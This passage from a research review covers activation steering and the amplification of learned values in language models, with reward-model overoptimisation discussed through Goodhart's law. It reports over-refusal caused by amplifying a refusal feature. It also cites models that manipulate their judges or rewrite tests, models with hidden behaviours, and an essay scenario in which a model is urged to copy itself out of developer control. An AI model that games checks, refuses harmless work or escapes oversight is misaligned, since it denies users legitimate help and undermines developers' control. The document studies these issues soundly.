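Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the usable range of steering strengths for 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, all related to social bias or politics. It tested the model at nine strengths from −20 to 20 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. For all 29 features, accuracy largely held up between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers sampled only ten answers per question, so the test could have missed small losses within the range.

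Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested a wider variety of traits on Llama 3.1 8B. Their 50 behaviours included personality traits, deception, punctuation habits, and personas such as pirates and Albert Einstein. They built the vectors with the method from Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. For each behaviour, they used five prompts to elicit it and five to elicit opposite or neutral behaviour, and combined every prompt with 20 questions. They tried coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance.

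For most behaviours, the trait score rose and then fell as the steering coefficient increased, peaking at a low or moderate value. Coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at high coefficients. The trait probably fades because incoherent text can't express a personality. A few behaviours, mainly formatting habits, benefited from stronger steering.

Across all the trials, steered answers averaged 44 for relevance, compared with about 80 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt. Like Golden Gate Claude, the steered model often expressed the trait instead of answering the question. For personality traits, steering scored slightly higher than prompting the same model, at 90.8 against 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, it scored only 51.4 against 89.1, apparently because a direction that can strengthen a disposition can't supply the details of a person's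 life.

Bas and Novak found that steering vectors built from more examples worked best at higher coefficients, and they illustrate this with a vegan persona. A steering vector is an average, so extra examples mainly reduce its noise, and a less noisy vector can be amplified more. With ExPO, however, more preference data lowered the best weight.

Researchers can detect another kind of damage in summaries by checking them against the original text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and reading level of summaries by 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. At a strength of 1, they added the average difference between the two groups of examples once. They tested strengths up to 5 in both directions.

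Quality fell substantially in every model beyond a strength of about 2, though larger models tolerated stronger steering. The models first invented facts that suited the trait, such as happy events the article didn't mention. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the trait. Steering sentiment caused more invention than steering reading level, perhaps because a writer can simplify a text without adding anything.

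On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the sentiment score kept rising over the whole range of steering strengths. Such a score doesn't fall when the model invents a happy event or strings cheerful words together, so it can't show where steering becomes harmful. Braun and colleagues got the best balance by combining moderate steering with a prompt that asked for the same trait. On a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, steering at a strength of 0.5 with such a prompt changed sentiment as much as steering alone did at about 1.5.

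### Amplifying refusal

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, safer by strengthening its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. They listed the features that were active while the model refused one such request, clamped the candidates in turn, and kept the feature that raised refusals most consistently. The table shows the effect of clamping that feature at two values. The last row shows the unsteered model with a prompt that told it to consider safety.

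| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Feature at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Safety prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |

The drawbacks grow much faster than the benefit. Raising the steering value from 10 to 12 increased refusal of unsafe prompts by 5 points, but it also increased refusal of safe prompts by 28 points and lowered scores by 23 points on MMLU and 34 points in mathematics.

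Over-refusal, the refusal of safe prompts, happens because some harmless questions resemble dangerous ones. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a computer program. A model with a stronger tendency to refuse will refuse more of these questions.

The drop in accuracy is more surprising, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers. The steered model got more questions wrong, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than the other options.

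To test whether amplifying refusal lowered benchmark scores because safety conflicts with ability, the researchers amplified a feature for Western philosophy in the same model. This could lower scores even more than amplifying refusal did, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from the steering itself. But the researchers used a small autoencoder, and a larger one might contain a refusal feature with narrower effects.

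A test on Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result. Clamping a refusal feature at 2.5 raised the refusal rate from 59.8% to 80.0% on unsafe prompts and from 3.1% to 11.9% on safe prompts, and lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1%.

### Amplifying honesty and compassion

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, built vectors for honesty and compassion in Llama 3.3 70B, using 50 scenarios for each. Each honesty scenario gave the model a role and a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and an affected user then asked about the mistake. The honest and dishonest versions of the prompt differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. In the compassion scenarios, the model answered people in distress under instructions to be either compassionate or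 dismissive.

Each vector is scaled so that a coefficient of 1 covers the gap between the two averages. For a typical dishonest activation, the coefficient therefore acts like the amplification weight w along this one direction.

In the main test, steering had to overcome the bad instruction the model received. With plain addition, the best coefficients were 4 for honesty and 2 for compassion, so adding the natural gap unscaled wasn't enough, possibly because the researchers added the vector at a single layer, while the instruction influences all of them.

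The paper compares plain addition with two methods it introduces. Both leave a token's activation alone if it is already on the good side of a boundary between the two groups. Otherwise, the target method moves the activation to the same point for every token, while the mirror method moves it in proportion to its distance from the boundary.

Suppose that dishonest responses average 2 along the honesty direction, that honest ones average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the boundary is at 4. With the coefficients that the researchers chose for honesty, three tokens would end up here:

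| Starting point | Plain addition, coefficient 4 | Target method, coefficient 36 | Mirror method, coefficient 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 24 | 25 |
| 3.9 | 19.9 | 24 | 4.7 |
| 7 | 23 | 7 | 7 |

The target lies 36 standard deviations above the honest average, so neither method keeps every activation in its normal range. Both limit the damage mainly by leaving some tokens unchanged, and the mirror method also moves borderline tokens very little. In the honesty experiment, both methods on average moved activations only about a third as far as plain addition did.

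The next table gives the results on Llama. Another language model graded honesty and compassion from 0 to 100.

| Setting | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good instruction, no steering | 93 | 82% | 81 | 82% |
| Bad instruction, no steering | 24 | – | 25 | – |
| Plain addition | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Target method | 77 | 66% | 75 | 78% |
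| Mirror method | 62 | 79% | 71 | 82% |

All three methods recovered much of the trait, but none fully restored honesty. The mirror method preserved general knowledge best but produced the least honesty and compassion. Herbster and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal honesty, so part of the mirror method's advantage may come from steering less.

Plain addition failed badly at higher coefficients. With compassion steering, MMLU accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Replies to people in distress grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at coefficients of 4 and above. Even at the chosen coefficient of 2, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% over a ten-turn conversation, while it remained stable with the mirror method.

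These results don't all carry over to other models. On Qwen3.6 27B, plain addition restored the most honesty, scoring 80, compared with 66 for the target method and 54 for the mirror method. It also didn't lengthen the replies.

The honesty vector may partly represent resistance to a bad instruction. When the researchers steered only the tokens Llama generated, not the prompt tokens, the honesty score reached only about 40. Much of the improvement therefore came from changing how the model processed the instruction. The grader also gave its highest marks for full disclosure, so the score can't measure whether a steered model discloses too much.

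The vector did work outside the scenarios used to derive it. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the target method raised the share of honest answers from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the mirror method raised it to 75.5%. On the AuditBench models, which have hidden behaviours, an automated investigator with honesty steering identified the behaviour in 83% to 91% of cases, compared with 42% to 44% without steering.

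Herbster and colleagues also steered the impostors in a game based on *Among Us*, where a few players must deceive the rest. The other players won 49% of games without steering, 95% when the target method made the impostors more honest, and 80% with the mirror method. The researchers attribute the change to honesty because, they say, neither method measurably reduces ability. But the target method lowered this model's MMLU score by 16 points, so its impostors may also have played worse, which makes the mirror method's result better evidence for the effect of honesty.

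Making Llama more honest did not restore all its other good qualities. Fine-tuning it on risky financial advice made about 41% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. The target method then raised its honesty on MASK well above the original model's, but 24% of its answers were still misaligned, compared with 21% with the mirror method.

Users may also want a model to sound kind when kindness has little to do with the question. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) steered two Llama models toward 14 styles during MMLU questions, using Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a description of a style into a set of features and strengths. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 46% of the questions correctly with steering and 66% when the researchers requested the style in the prompt instead. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 73% with steering and 87%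 with prompting.

The loss of accuracy varied greatly between styles. On the smaller model, accuracy was 61% with a concise style but only 33% with an emotional one. Accuracy generally fell most with styles missing from ordinary exam answers, where the tool had to change the text most. Some of the loss may reflect broken formatting, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required tag.

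Prompting kept accuracy high partly because it changed style less. On the larger model, it raised the average style score only from 3.09 to 3.11 out of 5, while steering raised it to 3.57. Auto Steer sets the steering strength automatically, so this test can't show whether weaker steering would have preserved both style and accuracy.

### Activations outside the familiar range

Strong steering produces activations that the later layers never learned to process. This would explain why all 29 features in Anthropic's test had the same usable range, and why a philosophy feature did as much damage as a refusal feature. If the meaning of the feature were the main problem, these results should have varied more from one feature to another.

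Adding a vector usually makes the activation longer, much as strong guidance lengthens an image generator's latent. Some methods therefore rotate the activation toward the wanted direction and keep its length fixed. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, describe the simplest rotation. Scale the activation and the direction d to length 1, and choose the cosine similarity a that they should have afterwards. The rotated activation is

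a × d + √(1 − a²) × u

Here u is the part of the original activation at right angles to d, rescaled to length 1. The program then restores the activation's original length.

Rotation keeps the activation's length from growing, but it still weakens the other information in it. If the original activation had no component along d, rotation shrinks its contribution to 87% of its former size at a = 0.5 and to 44% at a = 0.9. The result has a normal length but may still be unlike anything the later layers have processed.

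Nguyen and colleagues report a similar trade-off on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Plain addition lowered benchmark performance by 10% to 20% when it achieved the intended change in 30% to 40% of cases. An existing method that rotates activations within one fixed plane preserved performance but succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases.

### Entangled traits

Steering can also cause side effects at moderate strengths, which the size of the change to the activations can't explain. Anthropic found that, at strengths where Claude kept its general knowledge, amplifying a feature for discussions of gender bias raised a measure of age bias by 13%. An anti-abortion feature changed the model's answers about immigration more than a feature for concerns about immigration did.

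Such effects can occur when two directions overlap. If a compassion direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a direction for long answers, adding 10 units of compassion also moves the activations 3 units along the length direction, so steering amplifies length as a spurious feature. The overlap isn't always harmful. Steering with two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, reduced Claude's scores on all nine kinds of social bias that Anthropic measured.

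Braun and colleagues found that steering one property of a summary generally left the others unchanged. The exception was that steering toward toxicity also made the sentiment more negative, though steering sentiment did not significantly affect toxicity.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to reduce this interference directly. If h is the original activation and x the steered one, they define the collateral damage as

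(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ describes how strongly ordinary activations use each direction and how directions occur together, so a change in a heavily used direction counts as more damage. The COAST method searches for the least damaging activation that has the required length and cosine similarity to d.

On six benchmarks, the correlation between this damage and accuracy was below −0.9. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers varied the steering strength. Stronger steering increases the damage and lowers accuracy, so the two would be correlated under almost any explanation.

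Comparing COAST with simple rotation is a better test, since simple rotation ignores Σ. Across four models, their average accuracy differed by at most 0.33 points, and steering success was also similar. Accounting for entanglement therefore added very little beyond the effect of keeping the activation's length fixed. One reason may be that COAST can only adjust the parts of the activation outside d. If d itself combines compassion with wordiness, every method that moves the activation along d will add both.

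### Directions that change with the context

Using a single vector also means assuming that a trait corresponds to the same direction in every text. Braun (2025) examined this assumption in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the differences within each pair of examples pointed the same way across pairs and the two groups of examples were well separated along the resulting vector. Different styles of training prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall.

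Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the trait. Bas and Novak, by contrast, found no relationship between separation and steering success across their 50 behaviours. The results may differ because Bas and Novak measured separation as the raw distance between the averages, which ignores how widely the examples scatter around them.

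In the honesty experiment, the boundary between honest and dishonest activations was unreliable in some contexts. On Llama, ordinary exam questions and everyday requests fell near or below it, although they contained nothing dishonest. The target method therefore moved these harmless tokens to its distant target, which Herbster and colleagues think caused the 16-point loss on MMLU. The mirror method made much smaller changes to tokens near the boundary.

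Other methods adjust the strength with a separate detector. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) train a classifier at each layer to distinguish text with an unwanted property, such as toxicity, from text that steering should leave alone. Its estimate g, between 0 and 1, sets the strength for each token:

new activation = (1 − g) × original activation + g × steered activation

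If the classifier gives a harmless token a score g of 0.05, the token receives 5% of the usual change. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that scaling the change this way consistently improved the trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving general performance.

Braun and colleagues used a simpler rule when steering summaries. They did not steer any token whose activation already showed more of the trait than the average positive example. This degraded the text less but also weakened the steering.

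These methods are better at restoring a missing trait than at amplifying one already present. The classifier reduces steering once the text no longer looks toxic, and a token on the honest side of the boundary isn't steered. A developer who wanted more honesty than the model normally shows would have to move the boundary, which would alter more tokens and bring back some of the damage.

Steering can also cause harm that tests under familiar conditions miss. Goyal and Daumé found in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that steering models to refuse fewer harmless requests mostly preserved their general abilities but made their safety behaviour less reliable when conditions changed.

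## Whether more of a learned value is better

Preference training usually stops while the reward is still rising, so another step in the same direction should often improve the model. How far the model can move in that direction before it stops improving depends on how people would judge outputs more extreme than the ones they saw, and the training data contain little evidence about that.

### The case for going further

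Developers hold preference training back on purpose with a KL penalty, because they know that the reward is only a proxy.

Let V be the true value of an output, meaning how good people would find it if they judged it well. If amplifying by w has the same effect as dividing the penalty by w, the average true value changes with w at the rate

Cov(R, V)/β

More amplification helps as long as the covariance is positive, meaning that the amplified model's higher-reward outputs also tend to have higher true value. Developers choose a reward because it has this property on ordinary outputs. The trained model would be the best one on the line only if the covariance reached zero exactly at w = 1, which would be a coincidence. If the penalty was set cautiously, the best point is more likely to lie beyond w = 1.

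Errors in the reward need not undermine this argument. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy still ranks outputs correctly if it overrates them all equally, so selecting by it does no harm. Random errors waste effort without reversing the gain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The true reward then rises by a fixed fraction of the proxy's rise, equal to the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the true reward and noise variances. If the two variances are equal, a proxy gain of 4 brings a true gain of 2.

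Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a broader result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the true value has no upper limit, the error is independent of it, and both have light tails, so that extreme values are exponentially rare. Weakening the KL penalty then raises the average true value without limit.

The ExPO experiments support the argument. Zheng and colleagues improved all twelve open models they tested on both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. The MT-Bench gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.66 points. Trying a few weights also takes little compute, so a developer who finds no improvement hasn't wasted much.

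### Goodhart's law

More of a learned value may not be better, mainly because the comparisons behind a preference direction come from ordinary outputs. Raters who prefer an answer that admits a mistake to one that hides it may still dislike an answer that lists every possible doubt.

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

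Regressional Goodhart occurs because noise in the proxy raises some outputs' scores. The outputs with the highest scores tend to be among these, so their true value is lower than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. When the noise is normally distributed, as in the calculation above, it shrinks the gain but never turns it into a loss.

Extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, matters most for amplification. Sometimes the fitted relationship was too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve that looks nearly straight in the observed range. In other cases the relationship itself changes beyond some boundary, as the one between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal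 Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation increases.

Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a measure stops it from tracking the goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises them without teaching anyone. Gao and colleagues give an example closer to this topic. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to score long answers higher, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better.

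In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. Gao and colleagues thought the language models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this. In 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, by Wang, Tian and colleagues, surveyed cases in which models manipulate the judge that scores them or rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass.

### An illustration with quality and length

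An invented example shows how a proxy that works well on ordinary answers can fail when amplified. Let each answer have a quality q and a length l, measured so that both are independent standard normals in the reference model. A length of 0 is average. The proxy likes length a little, while true value falls as length moves away from average in either direction:

proxy = q + 0.5l

true value = q − 0.5l²

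Tilting by strength k means multiplying each answer's probability by exp(k × proxy). This moves the average quality to k and the average length to 0.5k, and leaves both variances at 1. The average of l² is the squared mean plus the variance, or 0.25k² + 1, so the expected true value is

k − 0.5(0.25k² + 1) = k − 0.125k² − 0.5

| k | Average proxy | Average length | Average true value | Correlation of proxy and true value |
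|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 3 | 1.0 | −0.14 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 4 | −0.5 | −0.21 |

True value peaks at k = 4 and returns to its starting level at k = 8, while the proxy rises steadily. On the reference model's answers, the proxy has a correlation of 0.73 with true value, so it would pass an ordinary check. The correlation falls to zero exactly at the peak, which follows from the covariance formula.

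If preference training took the model to k = 1, then k equals w, and amplification helps up to w = 4. If training had already reached k = 4, any amplification would do harm. The direction is the same in both cases, so inspecting it can't show which side of the peak the trained model is on.

### Measured curves for reward models

Gao and colleagues measured this kind of decline in language models. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they call the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

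They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score first rose and later fell as the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fit the gold scores well:

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

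The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute b, which produces the decline, mainly to extremal Goodhart. The quality-and-length example has the best-of-n shape, with a of about 1.26 and b of 0.2. On that curve, the gain disappears at twice the distance of the peak. On the reinforcement learning curve, it disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of that curve's own peak, so the decline is more gradual.

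The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that its predictions still held at 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller b. More training data also improved gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

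In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It worked like early stopping, although they warn that other training settings might change this. If the result holds, a penalty makes a model safer only by limiting how far it moves, and amplification removes that limit.

### The same decline in direct preference training

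Models trained directly on comparisons, with methods such as DPO, can get worse in the same way. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

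Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model, and the reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues also fit these curves. The smallest model's win rate fell almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. With weak penalties, most runs performed best after only a quarter of the data.

A model trained past its peak is a poor candidate for amplification. The twelve models that Zheng and colleagues improved had evidently stopped training before reaching their peaks. Whether training stopped short varies by model, so developers have to check each time.

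Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well length alone explained each model's implicit reward. It explained more in smaller models and in models trained under tight penalties. This complicates the case for amplification, because a model trained under a tight penalty has the most room left to improve, but its learned direction may reflect length more. Correcting for length during training changed the curve but did not prevent the decline.

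They attribute part of the problem to the limits of training on comparisons. Training widens the gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one, but it can make both less likely. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody compared. In a small artificial test, all three methods moved substantial probability to such answers.

Amplification would greatly worsen any shift of probability toward answers that no one has judged. Suppose the reference model gives 40% to a preferred answer, 40% to a rejected one and 20% to all other answers, which no one has judged. Training lowers the preferred answer to 20% and the rejected one to 10%. This doubles the ratio between them, as intended, but raises the unjudged answers to 70%. At w = 2, amplification raises them to 95%.

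### How much data a larger step needs

More feedback should allow more optimisation, but the allowance grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that M comparisons can support in a model that moves a KL divergence of K from its reference. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The theory treats optimisation as choosing the best of many independent draws from a normal distribution. The highest of N draws grows only as √(2 log N), and comparisons give no information about answers they don't include. Once K passes about log M, moving further adds nothing. The formula doesn't predict a decline, which would require another fault in the proxy.

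In the experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold standard, and the researchers trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to show which fits better. For the larger proxies, the square root fit better when the labels had no noise.

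Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6. By the formula, 500 times as much data raises the ceiling on the gain by about 40%. When amplification only shifts a bell curve, KL divergence grows with the square of w, so the largest useful w also rises by about 40%. This theory leaves out real reward models' ability to generalise from one answer to another, so its exact figures aren't a rule for setting w.

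### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors have heavy tails, meaning extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose one meaningless string of text receives a proxy reward of 1,000, and the reference model writes it once in a billion answers. A policy that writes it once in 100 answers, and otherwise matches the reference model, gains about 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.15, less than the 0.19 produced by sampling two ordinary answers and keeping the better one.

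Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors in a proxy reward are heavy-tailed, there are always policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, but no more true value than that model. They think training would often lead to other policies instead.

If training found such a string, amplification would be disastrous. The trained model would be ten million times as likely as the reference model to write the string, and the formula raises that ratio to the power w. At w = 1.5, the amplified model would write the string in 97% of its answers. The trained model's small KL divergence from the reference would not have revealed this risk.

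An error with a thicker tail than the goal's can also make the proxy negatively correlated with the goal among the highest scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds this when the proxy equals the goal plus an error that follows a power law.

Current reward models don't appear to have this fault. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the reward model behind Starling, and the scores were close to a normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would have required over 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might still find worse cases.

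Light tails aren't enough for safety, because Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall anyway. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors depend on the quality of the answer. In one of their examples, the proxy is right on average at every level of true value, but its errors are large for middling answers and zero for very good and very bad ones. The proxy then gives its highest scores to middling answers that it overrates, and optimizing harder for the proxy never raises the true value of the selected answers above 1 standard deviation. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) accordingly classifies the possible effects without assuming that the error is independent of the goal.

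### What safe amplification of a value requires

Amplifying a value such as honesty or helpfulness is safe only under certain premises:

- The direction tracks the value.
- More of the value is better over the whole range.
- The model stays competent there.
- Someone can detect the peak without relying on the same proxy.

Directions often track something other than what their labels suggest. The honesty vector for Llama, for instance, worked partly by helping the model resist a dishonest instruction. Developers can check for this by testing a direction in settings unlike the examples it was learned from, or by amplifying it strongly in private to expose defects before releasing the model with a smaller weight. Both checks depend on testers recognising unwanted effects.

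Whether more of a value is better depends on how one defines it. If honesty means not lying, more may always be better, but a grader of honesty may also reward disclosure, and a model that discloses everything will break confidences. A model can clearly be too cautious, since strengthening its tendency to refuse makes it turn away harmless questions.

Small steps avoid the need to settle this for the whole range. A developer who raises w slightly has to assume only that a little more is better from the current position, and can then collect fresh feedback on the new outputs before moving again. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning. If a model covers a total distance d in n equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

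b × d × log n

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so the early rounds add the most. The estimate assumes that a and b stay constant from round to round, and it can't hold for arbitrarily small steps.

In the quality-and-length example, the average length at k = 2 is 1. Accurate new comparisons at that point would show that longer answers are now worse, which would change the best straight-line proxy from q + 0.5l to q − l. Another step of 2 with the new proxy gives an average true value of 3.0, twice what the old proxy reaches at k = 4.

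Fresh feedback wouldn't help if the bias toward length came from the raters, because they would keep choosing longer answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this gap between what people choose and what they intend. Wang, Tian and colleagues add that models and evaluators trained in alternation can end up with the same blind spots instead of removing them.

The premise that the model stays competent is the easiest to check, because exam scores and counts of repeated phrases don't depend on the value being amplified. Developers can set a limit for each and stop amplifying when the model crosses it. Such limits would have ruled out the strongest honesty and compassion steering, whatever the graders thought of its tone.

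### Finding the peak

The last premise is harder to meet, because the proxy keeps rising past the peak and any measure with the same bias will rise with it. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four possible patterns as optimisation grows stronger: true reward may improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the turning point in methods such as best-of-n, but it needs a sample of true rewards.

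They also state a theorem that true reward changes direction at most once, which would make the search simple, but the stated conditions are too weak to guarantee this. Suppose the proxy is normally distributed with mean k and variance 1, and an output with proxy score x has a true value of 1 + sin x. The average true value is then about 1 + 0.61 sin k, which keeps rising and falling as k increases. It is reasonable to expect a single peak only if true value rises and falls just once as the proxy increases, so a developer who has found one peak can't assume that there are no others.

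The covariance formula suggests a direct test. A developer can sample answers at the current weight, have people judge them carefully, and check whether the judgements still rise with the implicit reward. A correlation near zero means the model is close to a peak, and the developer can learn this without generating answers at weights past the peak. But the correlation is small near the peak, so measuring it takes many judgements.

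Stopping early is cheap by comparison. In the quality-and-length example, k = 3 gives 94% of the gain available at k = 4.

Zheng and colleagues made their measure more independent by choosing the extrapolation weight with a reward model that was not used to train any of the twelve models. Such a model can still share a bias with the original reward if both learned from people or AI judges who favour long answers. Measuring the task itself is safer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case from Wahi (2026) in which a prompt change raised a score for well-aligned explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the expected wording, without improving the system's precision at finding defects.

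### Values in situations that nobody judged

Alignment researchers also disagree about whether values learned in ordinary tasks will hold in unfamiliar, high-stakes situations. They lack the same evidence about how a learned value behaves beyond what training covered, although no direction is amplified in this case.

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an online essay by a former neural network researcher, finds hope in the fact that Claude's ethical behaviour seems to generalise well from training on chats and small tasks, and that some people apply their principles to new situations as soon as they understand them. It also warns that a trained value may have an unexpected scope. A far more capable version of Claude might notice that humans are only a small share of the beings it could help, and act on that. The essay compares this to showing a two-tined fork to a vision system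 that has learned to recognise forks with three to five tines.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the most pessimistic argument. They study an agent that fully maximises a fixed objective, knows its environment well, and earns reward only for outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, almost any such objective leads to catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

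Under these conditions, an incompetent system is safe. A robot with random controls falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot with a slightly wrong goal can rearrange the world to suit that goal. The steered models that produced gibberish failed harmlessly, so their failures are a poor guide to what amplification would do in a much more capable system.

The theorem is about full maximisation, which amplification approaches only as w grows without limit. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. Moderate amplification might therefore work, provided someone knows the right amount.

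The essay proposes that developers rely less on extrapolation and train models directly on the decisions that matter most, such as what to do when a user argues persuasively that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control. Physical Intelligence's engineers made a similar choice when they gave their robots stricter labels rather than higher guidance weights. The essay warns that such training could backfire if it conflicts with everything else a model has learned, because a model that reasons well might conclude that it had been mistaken about its goals.
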